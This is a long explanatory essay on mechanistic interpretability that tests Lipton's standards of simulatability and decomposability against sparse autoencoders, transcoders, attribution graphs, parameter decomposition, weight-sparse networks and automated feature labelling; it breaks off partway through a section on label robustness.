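# Mechanistic interpretability as decomposability without simulatability

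## What it means to simulate a model and what it means to explain its parts

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that takes trained neural networks apart and tries to explain how the parts produce the behaviour of the whole. A neural network is a program that runs on a very large collection of numbers. A training procedure written by people sets these numbers, and a person who reads them learns almost nothing from them. In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, the researcher Chris Olah compares the numbers to a compiled computer program, the machine code that a processor runs and that people can hardly read, and compares interpreting them to reverse engineering.

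Whether such work succeeds depends on what counts as understanding a model, and papers on interpretability long left that open. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, the machine learning researcher Zachary Lipton (2016) complained that papers called models interpretable without defining the word and used it to mean several different things. He first distinguished transparency, which concerns how a model works, from post-hoc explanation. A post-hoc explanation, such as a written justification for a diagnosis, can be useful without revealing how the model works. Lipton counted attempts to uncover the significance of a model's parameters as work on transparency, which would include mechanistic interpretability even though it starts from a finished network.

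### Two standards of transparency

Simulatability is the strict standard, which a model meets if a person can contemplate the entire model at once. Lipton turned this into something like a test, in which the person takes the input data and the model's parameters and, in reasonable time, steps through every calculation that leads to the prediction.

Lipton allowed for two subtypes of simulatability, one based on the total size of the model and one based on the computation needed for a single prediction. The two can differ because a large model may need little computation for any one prediction. Lipton's example is the decision tree, a branching series of questions. A tree with twenty yes-or-no questions on every path is simulatable in the second sense, because a person can follow one path in a few minutes, but not in the first, because it has more than a million end points and nobody can survey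 them all.

He conceded that "reasonable" is subjective, but thought human cognition is so limited that people could disagree about the threshold by several orders of magnitude at most. No type of model meets this standard merely by being of that type, which conflicts with the common view that linear models and decision trees are interpretable and neural networks are not. A deep enough tree, or a long enough list of rules, is harder to follow than a compact neural network.

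Lipton's second standard, decomposability, requires that each input, parameter and calculation in a model have an intuitive explanation. A node in a decision tree might correspond to a plain description such as "patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150", and a weight in a linear model might represent the strength of association between one input and the outcome. The standard does not limit the number of parts, but it requires each input to be individually interpretable, which disqualifies some models with anonymous or heavily engineered inputs.

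A model can also be easy to simulate without being decomposable. Take one that multiplies three numbers by three weights and adds up the results, where the numbers come from a bank that calls them only V1, V2 and V3. Anyone can do the sum on paper, and nobody outside the bank can say what it is about. (Lipton's remaining notion, algorithmic transparency, concerns the training procedure, for instance whether one can prove that it converges to a unique solution.)

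Researchers still classify models by these standards, though their definitions vary. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) compared sixteen interpretable methods on 216 datasets. They classed linear models as decomposable and decision trees, which they limited to six levels, as simulatable. They call a model decomposable if people can analyse its components independently. The survey *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) is stricter, requiring that a person be able to understand every part without additional tools. Mechanistic interpretability would fail that requirement because nobody finds the meaningful parts of a large network by eye. Lipton required only an intuitive explanation, regardless of how people arrived at it.

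### A linear model with 10,000 inputs

The two standards come apart most plainly in the kind of model that people usually call interpretable. Suppose a hospital predicts each patient's risk of readmission from 10,000 named measurements: age, blood pressure, number of earlier admissions and so on. The model multiplies each measurement *x* by a weight *w* and adds up the results:

score = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*₁₀₀₀₀*x*₁₀₀₀₀

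Every weight has a meaning. If the weight on earlier admissions is 0.3, each earlier admission adds 0.3 to the score, other things being equal. But one prediction takes 10,000 multiplications and nearly as many additions. Nobody can do that in their head, and with a pencil, at ten seconds for each multiplication and the addition that follows it, the calculation would take about 28 hours. In a later magazine version of *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton made the general point that linear models lose simulatability when they have very many inputs, and lose decomposability when the inputs are heavily engineered.

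Explained weights are useful even to someone who never computes the model's output. Lipton describes a model that predicted death from pneumonia and assigned a lower risk to patients who also had asthma. The pattern in the data was real, because hospitals treated those patients more aggressively, but a hospital that used the model to decide whom to treat first would have given them less care. In a linear model, the pattern would appear as a negative weight on asthma, and a doctor could catch the problem by reading that weight alone.

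Lipton nonetheless warned against accepting this kind of explanation blindly, because the weights depend on which other inputs the model includes. His example is flu vaccination, whose association with flu risk can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also has inputs for old age, infancy or immune deficiency. In an invented population, 80% of 1,000 old people and 20% of 1,000 young people are vaccinated. The vaccine halves the risk in both groups, from 20% to 10% among the old and from 4% to 2% among the young. Then 84 of the 1,000 vaccinated people catch flu, against 72 of the 1,000 unvaccinated. A linear model with vaccination as its only input gives it a positive weight, about 1.2 percentage points of added risk. Adding age as a second input makes the weight on vaccination negative, about 6 points of reduced risk.

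The weight is correctly labeled in both models, since it measures an association between vaccination and flu in each. But a reader who took the first weight as a measure of the vaccine's effect would be badly wrong. Analyzing components independently, which Billa and colleagues made the criterion for decomposability, therefore requires care even when each component is a single named number.

### Weights, activations and layers

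A neural network consists of many such sums arranged in layers, with each layer working on the output of earlier ones. Each unit, or neuron, multiplies the numbers it receives by its own weights, adds them up and passes on the total after a simple adjustment. One common adjustment, called ReLU, replaces negative totals with zero. Without an adjustment like this, the whole network would be equivalent to one large linear model. The weights stay fixed once training ends, but the numbers that pass through the network, called activations, change with every input.

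Today's language models are mostly transformers, which have a few more components. Text enters as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token the network keeps a running list of numbers, the residual stream, and every layer adds to that list twice. First the attention heads bring in information from other tokens. Then a block of neurons, the multilayer perceptron (MLP), transforms what is there. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out that the list at any depth equals the original token values plus everything the components have added so far, so researchers can take the model apart by asking what each component contributed.

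Networks do rather well on the condition about inputs. Lipton observed in the later version that deep networks tend to run on raw or lightly processed data, while linear models often need heavily engineered inputs to match their performance. Weights in the middle of a network are harder to explain than those in the hospital model, which connect a named measurement to a named risk. They connect one neuron to another, so explaining them requires first knowing what those neurons stand for.

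In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) explained a small part of an image-recognition network called InceptionV1. They found neurons that respond to curves at a particular angle. The weights connecting a simpler curve detector in an earlier layer to such a neuron form a five-by-five grid, with one weight for each position in a small patch of the image. The strong positive weights lie along a curve, so at each point of a large curve, the neuron checks for a small curve that runs the same way. As a test, the researchers set all the weights by hand according to this account, and the result behaved much like the original. The account explains the inputs to the sum, the weights and the calculation, as Lipton's second standard requires, but only for a tiny part of one network. Even in that part, Olah and colleagues did not understand the role of many smaller weights.

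### Features, superposition and circuits

Other neurons are hard to explain this way. One in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. To check whether cats and cars share some subtle quality that would account for this, Olah and colleagues generated images that excite the neuron. The images showed whiskers and eyes, furry legs and shiny car fronts, which have nothing in common. Neurons that respond to unrelated things are called polysemantic, and they make weights harder to explain too. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another neuron with five meanings, the single weight between them represents 25 connections that nobody can consider separately.

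For this reason researchers moved from neurons to features. A feature is a direction or pattern in the network's internal activity that researchers take to stand for one property of the input or output. In a layer with two neurons, the activity is a point on a plane, with one axis for each neuron. When a feature lies along an axis, a single neuron carries it, but when it lies at an angle between the axes, both neurons carry part of it, along with parts of other features. The same geometry applies to real layers, which have thousands of axes.

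According to the superposition hypothesis, networks mix features in this way because they store more features than they have neurons. Olah and colleagues found a neuron in InceptionV1 that detects cars, with wheels at the bottom and windows at the top. The next layer has no pure car neuron and spreads the car signal over several neurons that mostly detect dogs. This leaves more neurons for other uses, and later layers can still distinguish cars from dogs as long as the two do not appear in the same picture.

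In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) produced the effect on purpose by training very small networks to store five artificial features in two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important ones, each in its own dimension, and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network kept four, arranged in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, spread out like the corners of a pentagon.

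Features stored this way overlap, which Elhage and colleagues call interference. Neighbouring directions in a pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so a feature at full strength also registers on each of its neighbours at about 0.31. Features interfere less often when they are rarely active, and a function such as ReLU can filter out some of the interference. Adding dimensions also helps a lot, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

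The toy networks show that superposition can happen. It is less certain that it happens in large language models, where Barez and colleagues still describe it as a hypothesis. Polysemantic neurons are the most visible sign of superposition, but they can also form in networks with enough neurons for every feature to have its own.

Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, note that researchers use the word "feature" both for a pattern inside the network and for the thing the pattern represents, such as a curve or the Golden Gate Bridge. Philosophers call the first the vehicle of a representation and the second its content. Someone who labels a feature makes a claim about its content, and that claim can be false even though the pattern is real. People may also be unable to label a feature at all. Elhage and colleagues chose not to define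 features as properties that people understand, because a network that predicts how proteins fold might pick up an important chemical structure that is new to chemists. Such a feature would function in the network but have no intuitive explanation, at least at first.

A circuit is a set of connected parts, such as features, that together produce one behaviour of the network. Olah and colleagues traced a circuit in InceptionV1 that recognises dog heads. It runs across four layers, with one pathway for heads that face left and another for heads that face right. The two pathways inhibit each other, then meet in neurons that respond to a dog's head facing either way. In language models, the parts of a circuit may be features or whole components such as attention heads. Some researchers look for the circuit behind a general ability, and others trace how the network produced its answer to a particular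 prompt.

Elhage and colleagues use "decomposability" more narrowly than Lipton does, to mean that one can describe a network's activations in terms of features whose meaning does not depend on the values of other features. They value this property because it lets people "reason about the model without fitting the whole thing in our heads". That is a fair statement of what mechanistic interpretability researchers hope to do, and it means giving up simulatability from the start.

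A list of labelled features would not be enough to make a model decomposable in Lipton's sense. His parts are inputs, parameters and calculations, whereas a feature is a pattern of activations that researchers have to extract. They would also have to explain the weights and the calculations that turn one layer's features into the next layer's, as they did for the curve detectors. Williams and colleagues also doubt that a network has a single true division into parts, which would mean there is no one correct list of features to label. They think different divisions may serve different purposes, as they do in biology.

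Suppose researchers dealt with all of this and labeled every part of a large language model. Someone who had the labels would be much further from working through a single prediction than the reader of those 10,000 hospital weights. Would the network be decomposable in Lipton's sense, and would that be enough?

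## The parts that mechanistic interpretability finds

Before researchers can label every part of a network, they have to decide what the parts are. Polysemantic neurons are poor choices, as are whole attention heads and layers, which serve many functions. Researchers instead divide up a network's activations or its weights, or train a new network whose few connections are easy to tell apart from the start.

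### Dividing activity into features

A sparse autoencoder is an auxiliary network that researchers train on the activations of one layer of a model. It takes the layer's list of numbers, *x*, and converts it into a much longer list, *a*, with one number for each feature. It then tries to rebuild the original list from the features:

*a* = σ(*Ex*)

*x̂* = *Da*

*E* and *D* are grids of learned weights, and σ is a function that sets weak values to zero. Each row of *E* determines which pattern of activity switches a feature on. Each column of *D* is one feature's direction in the layer's activity, and the rebuilt list *x̂* is the sum of the active features' directions, each multiplied by the feature's strength. All the features together make up the dictionary.

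Training aims to make *x̂* close to *x* while keeping only a few features active at a time. One method is to minimise the squared difference between *x* and *x̂* plus a penalty for active features. Another is to keep only the strongest few features and set the rest to zero. Without the limit on active features, the autoencoder could copy the neurons, and its features would be as mixed as the neurons are.

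The pentagon of features from *Toy Models of Superposition* illustrates this. Suppose each row of *E* measures how far the activity points in one of the five directions. If a single feature is active at full strength, its row gives 1, the rows for its two neighbours give 0.31, and the other two give negative values. A threshold of 0.5 removes everything except the active feature, and *D* rebuilds the activity exactly. But if two features that are not neighbours are both active at full strength, their sum points in the direction of the feature between them, with a length of 0.62. The autoencoder would then find only that feature, which is inactive. The method relies on such features rarely being active together.

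Barez and colleagues recount that by mid-2024, sparse autoencoders could extract features from models with billions of parameters. Anthropic applied them that year to its Claude 3 Sonnet, and an autoencoder for one layer of OpenAI's GPT-4 had 16 million features.

### Transcoders and the replacement model

A sparse autoencoder describes the activity at one place in a network without explaining how the network calculated it. A transcoder gets closer to the calculation by predicting an MLP's outputs from its inputs, again using a few active features. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, trained transcoders on language models with 120 million to 1.4 billion parameters and found that the transcoders were at least on par with sparse autoencoders in sparsity, faithfulness and interpretability. Because a transcoder replaces the whole MLP,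 researchers can trace influences from one feature to another without interpreting the neurons in between.

At Anthropic, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features takes its input from the residual stream at one layer, but can contribute to the output of the MLP there and in every later layer. (A related tool, the crosscoder, rebuilds the activity of several layers from one shared set of features.) For the third layer, the equations are:

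*a*₃ = JumpReLU(*E*₃*x*₃)

*ŷ*₃ = *D*₁₃*a*₁ + *D*₂₃*a*₂ + *D*₃₃*a*₃

Here *x*₃ is the residual stream at layer 3, and *ŷ*₃ is the transcoder's estimate of that layer's MLP output. JumpReLU sets values below a threshold to zero and leaves larger ones unchanged. *D*₁₃ holds the contributions of layer 1 features to layer 3.

Ameisen and colleagues trained all the layers together, minimising the squared error of the estimates, summed across layers, plus a penalty for each feature of the form λ tanh(*c* · ‖*D*‖ · *a*), where ‖*D*‖ is the size of the feature's combined output weights. The tanh function rises from zero and levels off at one, so strengthening an already strongly active feature adds almost nothing to the penalty. The total penalty is therefore close to a count of active features.

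They trained dictionaries of 300,000 to 10 million features for a small 18-layer model, and of 300,000 to 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight commercial model. In the largest Haiku dictionary, an average of 235 features were active on each token, fewer than one in 100,000, and the normalised reconstruction error was 21.7%. The largest dictionary for the 18-layer model had a lower error, about 11.5%, with only 88 active features per token.

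Ameisen and colleagues build what they call a replacement model by substituting the transcoder's estimate for every MLP in the original and leaving the attention layers unchanged. For the 18-layer model, the best replacement had the same most likely next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test was fairly demanding because it excluded tokens that were easy for the original to predict. Still, errors build up as each layer works on the slightly wrong output of earlier ones, so the replacement is a poor guide to what the original does on any particular prompt.

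To study one prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a local replacement model. It reuses the attention patterns from the original model's run on that prompt, which determine how much information each token receives from the others, and the scaling factors that keep activations at a standard size. It also adds an error term equal to the difference between each MLP's output in that run and the transcoder's estimate. If an MLP put out 5 and the transcoder estimated 4.1, the error term is 0.9.

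After these corrections, the local replacement model matches the original model's output exactly, but this is not evidence that the features are good. Even a useless transcoder would match exactly, because enormous error terms would make up the difference.

### Attribution graphs

An attribution graph shows how the local replacement model produced its output. The nodes are the prompt's tokens, the features active on each token, the error terms and the most likely outputs. The strength of an edge from one feature to another is the first feature's activation multiplied by the weight between them.

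Because the attention patterns and scaling factors stay fixed, the edges leading into a feature on a single prompt add up exactly to its value before the threshold, just as separate contributions add up to the hospital's readmission score. But the hospital model uses the same weights for every patient, while many of the weights in an attribution graph depend on the attention patterns for that prompt.

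Even for a short prompt, the full graph can have millions of edges. Ameisen and colleagues prune it by removing nodes and edges that have little direct or indirect influence on the output. Their usual settings keep about a tenth of the nodes and reduce the share of behaviour the graph explains by about 20%. For one prompt about an acronym, a graph with 236 nodes scored 0.87 on their measure of completeness, and pruning it further to 55 nodes lowered the score to 0.70.

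### A worked example: the capital of the state containing Dallas

A companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025), applied the method to Haiku with the dictionary of 30 million features. One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Haiku correctly completes with "Austin". Haiku might first identify the state as Texas and then retrieve its capital, or it might have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin from similar sentences in its training data.

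The researchers looked at texts that activate each feature, then labelled the features and grouped related ones by hand. Their "capital" group includes four features that respond most strongly to that exact word and one that responds to equivalent words in several languages. These features differ slightly in meaning but seem to have the same function in this prompt.

In the resulting graph, the Dallas features activate a group of features for Texas. In parallel, the "capital" features activate a group that makes the model more likely to name a capital city. Both groups raise the probability of "Austin", partly directly and partly through features that promote that word. The replacement model thus takes two steps, but it also uses a shortcut, a direct edge from Dallas to the Austin features.

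To find out whether Haiku does the same, Lindsey and colleagues inhibited one group of features at a time inside Haiku itself, setting the features to a negative multiple of their usual values. Inhibiting the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but barely affected the name-a-capital features, and Haiku named other state capitals. Inhibiting the "capital" features weakened the name-a-capital features and left the Texas features largely unchanged. Inhibiting the name-a-capital features made Haiku complete the sentence with something other than a capital.

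They also ran the prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and found a group of features for California. When they turned the Texas features down and the California features up on the original Dallas prompt, Haiku answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that Haiku uses an intermediate representation of the state, because the result would be hard to explain if Haiku relied only on a memorised link between Dallas and Austin.

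Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that some of the agreement between the graph and the experiments is automatic. Their procedure holds activity at the altered values up to a chosen layer, so direct effects on features before that layer have to match the graph. They put more weight on changes in Haiku's answers, which the procedure does not guarantee.

The graph also contains error nodes, each representing what the dictionary missed at one layer and token. An error node has edges leading out but none leading in, so a reader can see how much it influenced other nodes but not what caused it. It also has no content that a reader could label. In the Dallas graph, the two steps are visible despite the error nodes. But when Haiku refused a request for a password-stealing macro, written with scrambled letters and odd capitalisation, almost all the nodes on the scrambled text were error nodes, and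 Ameisen and colleagues could not trace the refusal to its source.

The graph also treats attention patterns as fixed, so it does not explain how they are computed. When a multiple-choice question asks in what year World War II ended and 1945 is option B, Haiku answers B. The graph traces this answer to a feature that is active on tokens after the correct option's letter, but it does not show how Haiku selected 1945 as correct, because that happens through attention. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published examples come from that quarter.

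### Dividing weights into subcomponents

Features are patterns in the results of a network's calculations, whereas the weights are what the network calculates with. At the interpretability company Goodfire, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, tried to decompose the weights directly. They trained a small language model with four layers and 67 million parameters, then split each of its 24 weight matrices, including those in the attention layers, into a sum of simple pieces:

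*W* = *U*₁*V*₁ᵀ + *U*₂*V*₂ᵀ + … + Δ

A part here is one term of this sum, called a subcomponent. *V* and *U* are lists of numbers. The subcomponent measures how far the incoming activity points in the direction *V* and adds a corresponding amount of the direction *U* to the output. An MLP matrix in this model has about 2.4 million weights, but a single subcomponent takes only 3,840 numbers to write down. A matrix can have more subcomponents than rows or columns, which lets the method handle superposition. Training keeps the remainder, Δ, small.

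There are countless ways to split a matrix into such a sum, so Bushnaq and colleagues need further conditions to choose among them. They train another network to estimate, on a scale from 0 to 1, how important each subcomponent is for each token, and they favour decompositions in which few subcomponents matter at a time. They check the estimates by wholly or partly removing the subcomponents rated unimportant and penalising any change in the model's output.

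The output should stay the same whichever combination of unimportant subcomponents the researchers remove. Removing them all at once would be too weak a test, because two large contributions might cancel out and seem unimportant together although each matters alone. A lookup table could also pass that test, with a separate subcomponent for every training example that produced the right output for that example and was switched off for all others. Since nobody can try every combination, the researchers choose some at random and use an optimisation procedure to search for others that change the output most.

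The decomposition had room for 38,912 subcomponents, but only about 10,000 were used to any real extent. On average, 205 mattered for a given token. The number in use hardly changed when the researchers varied the capacity from half to four times the original. Transcoders trained on the same model found more features whenever the dictionary was larger, often by splitting a general feature into narrower ones. The stable count suggests that the model's weights limit how many subcomponents there are to find.

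Bushnaq and colleagues tested how much the subcomponents capture by measuring how well the model predicts text without the remainder Δ. The original model had an average loss of 2.71, where lower is better, and all the subcomponents together achieved 2.72. Keeping only those with some importance for the current token raised the loss to 2.94, and stricter cut-offs raised it to as much as 3.02. These differences are larger than they look, because the original model had already reached a loss of 2.94 after about 12% of its training. Replacing a single layer of GPT-4 with its 16-million-feature autoencoder raised the loss to the level GPT-4 had reached after 10% of its training, though comparisons between such different models are rough.

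The decomposition also fails when an attacker searches for supposedly unimportant subcomponents whose removal does the most harm. After 20 steps of searching, the model's predictions differed moderately from the original's, with a KL divergence (a measure of the gap between two sets of probabilities) of 0.83. After 320 steps, the divergence was 40, and the output was wrecked. Bushnaq and colleagues think complete robustness would be too much to ask, because an attacker can exploit noise in parts that the model hardly uses, but they do not know how much robustness is enough.

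The problem shows up in their account of how the model predicts `>` after the prompt `<u,v`. A graph with 14 subcomponents reproduces the prediction when the researchers remove everything else in the ordinary way, but fails completely under adversarial removals. For the same prediction just after `u`, the graph they pruned with adversarial removals has 162 subcomponents. The smaller graph includes some of the main pathways but omits most of the mechanism.

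The method handles attention better than attribution graphs do. In one layer, a pair of subcomponents that spans several attention heads makes the model attend to recent tokens, and removing their interaction destroys that pattern in every head that had it. Others have extended attribution graphs to attention, but according to Bushnaq and colleagues, they did not find a way to separate functions that several heads share.

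Researchers can also edit the subcomponents, because these are made of the model's own weights. Bushnaq and colleagues found one that is active on the first character of emoticons such as ":)". When they changed its output direction to favour the letter "o", the model tended to complete emoticons as surprised faces. Conventional fine-tuning on 947 examples achieved this with fewer side effects, and the researchers say they picked an easy case. Still, they used a label to find specific weights, and changing those weights had roughly the effect the label implied.

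### Training a network with few connections

Researchers can also train a network to be less tangled from the start, instead of untangling it afterward. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero, gradually reducing the number they kept. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. Each neuron then has few connections, which discourages the network from spreading a concept over many neurons.

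The parts are the network's own neurons and channels. A channel is a single position in the residual stream or in an attention head's internal lists. The connections are the nonzero weights. To find the circuit for a task, the researchers freeze as many parts as they can at their average values while the network still performs the task well. Each of their 20 tasks is a choice between two ways to continue a piece of code, such as closing a string with a single or double quotation mark.

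The sparse models' circuits were on average about 16 times smaller than those of dense models (ordinary ones, with nearly all weights in use) with a similar training loss. The circuits were also necessary for the tasks. Performance dropped severely when Gao and colleagues froze the parts inside a circuit and left the rest of the network intact.

The circuit for quotation marks has 12 parts and nine connections. An early MLP produces two signals. The first is positive for either kind of opening quotation mark, and the second is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. Later, an attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the string, where that signal determines which mark the network predicts. The circuit's main components have 41 connections to the rest of the network, so even here most of their connections serve some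 other purpose.

Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It averages a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text, and a high average indicates a list inside another list. Gao and colleagues predicted that a very long list would dilute the average and cause the network to close too few brackets. The full network did make this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability. Predicting an unfamiliar failure is a harder test of an explanation than reproducing behaviour already known to the researchers. But Gao and colleagues examined only three tasks in this detail, chosen because their circuits looked simple, and each took a researcher about a day.

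For a network of a given size, setting more weights to zero makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Widening the network while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed gives both smaller circuits and better predictions, because each neuron has fewer connections and training has more choice about where to put them. But Gao and colleagues could not yet keep the circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They also report that sparse networks take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense ones of similar ability, and doubt that sparse networks will ever match the most capable models.

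### Parts of the original and parts of a stand-in

Many of these parts belong to a separate model rather than to the network people want to understand. The features in Haiku's attribution graphs are parts of a transcoder that researchers trained to imitate Haiku's MLPs. If someone labelled all 30 million features and explained every connection, the transcoder might be decomposable in Lipton's sense. Whether the explanation also applied to Haiku would depend on how faithfully the transcoder imitated Haiku's MLPs.

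Ameisen and colleagues point out that a transcoder could reproduce every activation in its training data without error and still calculate differently from the original model. In their example, the model is given the pair Zagreb and Croatia and must name the counterpart to Copenhagen. With a separate transcoder for each layer, the graph contains a chain of Copenhagen and Denmark features that reinforce one another from layer to layer. The cross-layer transcoder skips these steps because a feature in the first layer can contribute directly to all the later ones. Its graph is easier to read, but it misrepresents the calculation if the original model builds up its answer gradually.

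They also made the same changes to activity in the original model and in the local replacement model, and compared the effects. The effects were reasonably similar one layer later, but the differences grew considerably over further layers. The Dallas experiments avoid part of this problem because they changed activity in Haiku itself, and Haiku's answer changed as a result. They support the coarse claim that something in Haiku representing Texas helps to produce "Austin", but they leave most of the graph's individual edges untested.

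The circuits that Gao and colleagues found belong to the network they studied, but they built that network to be easy to study. To learn about an ordinary dense model, they trained a sparse one alongside it, with "bridges" that translate each model's activity into the other's. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to produce the other mark. A second such experiment had a weaker effect. The sparse model is also a stand-in here, so the same doubts about faithfulness apply.

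Of these methods, only parameter decomposition explains an existing network in terms of its own weights, since the subcomponents and the remainder add up to exactly those weights. But Bushnaq and colleagues' graphs only show how strongly one subcomponent influenced another. Nobody could calculate the model's output from them, and how subcomponents combine inside the neurons is still mostly unexplored. Labeling all 10,000 subcomponents would therefore not make the model decomposable in Lipton's sense. The model is also tiny by current standards, and the methods applied to commercial models such as Haiku rely on stand-ins.

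## Whether each part has an explanation a person can follow

Lipton's definition requires an intuitive explanation of each input, parameter and calculation. The word "each" matters because an unexplained part may be the dangerous one. A doctor who understood every weight in the pneumonia model except the one on asthma would have missed the problem.

The names in the hospital model came with the data, but a network's features have to be named, and there are too many for people to do this by hand. At one minute per feature, someone working 2,000 hours a year would need 250 years to label the 30 million features in the largest Haiku dictionary. Researchers therefore have language models write most of the labels and other language models check them.

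### How language models write and score labels

To label a feature, researchers run the network on a large body of text and collect passages in which the feature is active. A language model reads these passages and writes a short description, such as "mentions of coffee and related terms". A second language model, the scorer, then receives the description and a set of test passages, and predicts how active the feature is on each token. The score is the Pearson correlation between the true activations *a* and the predictions *p*:

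*r* = Σ(*a* − *ā*)(*p* − *p̄*) / √[Σ(*a* − *ā*)² · Σ(*p* − *p̄*)²]

The sums run over all the tokens in the test passages, and *ā* and *p̄* are averages. A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly in step with the feature, and 0 means they are no better than chance.

Suppose a feature has a strength of 1 on the words "coffee" and "coffin" and 0 on everything else, and its label is "coffee". In a ten-word passage that contains "coffee" and "coffin" once each, the scorer would predict 1 for "coffee" and 0 for the other nine words, and the correlation between predicted and actual strengths would be 0.67. If the passage contained "coffee" but not "coffin", the same label would score 1. The score depends on the choice of text as well as on the label.

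*Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) introduced this method by having GPT-4 label all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2, an older OpenAI model. Over 1,000 labels, about one in 300, scored at least 0.8, and OpenAI acknowledged that the vast majority scored poorly. A follow-up, *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023), tested whether each neuron was active on all the texts its label covered and on no others. Even the most confidently scored labels had high error rates.

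A later reanalysis makes the early results look weaker still. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) reports that GPT-4's predictions for 400 of these neurons had a correlation of 0.16 with the true activations. OpenAI's files list the most strongly activating passages first, and a rule that ignored the label and predicted activity on the first five passages scored 0.23.

Recent scores for features are higher, though the models and texts differ. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) labelled features of Pythia-160M, a small open model, and scored them on four collections of text. The average correlation ranged from 0.57 to 0.71. They also used an easier test called detection, in which the scorer only has to tell passages that activate the feature from passages that do not. Average detection scores ranged from 0.66 to 0.69, where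 0.5 is chance.

These averages were fairly steady, but the scores of individual features were not. When van der Ben and colleagues drew a new random set of passages from the same collection, the ten features with the best correlations had no reliable overlap with the previous ten. This is a serious problem for explaining each part, because a reader has to know which labels to trust. It helps to check whether a feature reappears when researchers retrain the dictionary. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), features that reappeared were about 4.5 times as likely to get a perfect detection score as those that did not.

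Chen found a further weakness in a third kind of test, in which the scorer judges whether marked tokens fit the label. A public database of features crops most of its activating passages so that the most active token is in the middle. For 500 random features, a rule that only checked whether the middle token had a mark was right 98% of the time, averaged over activating and non-activating passages. The language models that read the labels were right 84% of the time. (The database does not keep the marks, so Chen reconstructed them from the software.) Chen found little sign that the language models relied on this shortcut, but a high score on such a test is weak evidence for a label when a rule that doesn't use the label can score higher.

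Chen then cut passages at random places to remove the position cue. A commercial decision model reached an average correlation of 0.33 over 49 features with the correct labels and 0.01 with shuffled labels. The labels therefore contain information about when features are active, but a correlation of 0.33 accounts for only about 11% of the variation in a feature's activity.

The best recent results come from letting a language model test and revise its own labels. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Input to Output*, built an agent that does this for up to ten rounds. To score a label, a language model writes prompts that should activate the feature and similar prompts that should not, and the score combines the success rates on both. On 100 features of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, the agent's labels scored 91.4%, compared with 78.3% for an earlier agent. The similar prompts make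 this a harder test than random passages would, and it would probably expose a "coffee" label that left out coffins. However, the agent used about 758,000 tokens per feature, so labelling 30 million features would take about 23 trillion tokens.

### When labels mislead

Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) found a feature that responds to both coffee and coffins. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, they examined public sparse autoencoders for Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta. One late-layer feature was automatically labelled "references to coffee", but it was active on the token "coff", which begins both words. They suppressed the feature and had the model continue a sentence about people lowering something at a funeral. The original model wrote about a coffin, whereas the altered model used words such as "casket". Another feature, labelled as being about Morocco, responded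 to "mor", including in "morsel" and "morals".

Ronge and colleagues argue that such cases undermine the claim that sparse autoencoders extract human concepts. These cases are less of a problem for decomposability, because Lipton did not require the parts to be concepts. "The letters c-o-f-f" would be an intuitive explanation of this feature, even though its label is wrong.

Other features in the study are harder to explain. One was labelled "references to drinks, particularly wine and coffee", but it was active on "cup of poison" and not on "coffee" alone. Another, supposedly about climate change, was active on more than 96% of all tokens, and it is hard to think of a short description that fits. Ronge and colleagues also found features that behaved as labelled, including one for coffee that worked in German and Japanese. They picked examples instead of drawing a random sample, so their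 study does not show how common bad labels are.

A label can also be true but not informative enough. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, examined 722 features that experts had labelled by hand in two small models. The experts had used only 235 different labels, and 82.1% of the features shared theirs with at least one other. "Plural nouns" alone covered 101 features. According to the experts' notes, some of these were active mainly in scientific contexts and others in several languages. A reader can learn from this label roughly what activates a feature, but not why the network has so many like it or what would go wrong without that one. The usual scores do not penalise shared labels, since a label can predict one feature well while predicting a hundred others equally well.

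McCann also cites a finding that dictionaries get similar label scores whether the networks they are built from are trained or have random weights. A network with random weights has learned nothing, so a good score can reflect patterns in the text that any network would pass along. A good score therefore doesn't show that the feature plays a part in something the network learned to do.

The same labels also may not apply when someone says the same thing in different words. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, compared the 20 most active features before and after replacing words with synonyms. They measured the overlap by dividing the number of features on both lists by the number on at least one list. They tested sparse autoencoders and transcoders for five small models, including GPT-2 and Gemma 2 2B, and averaged the results over layers.

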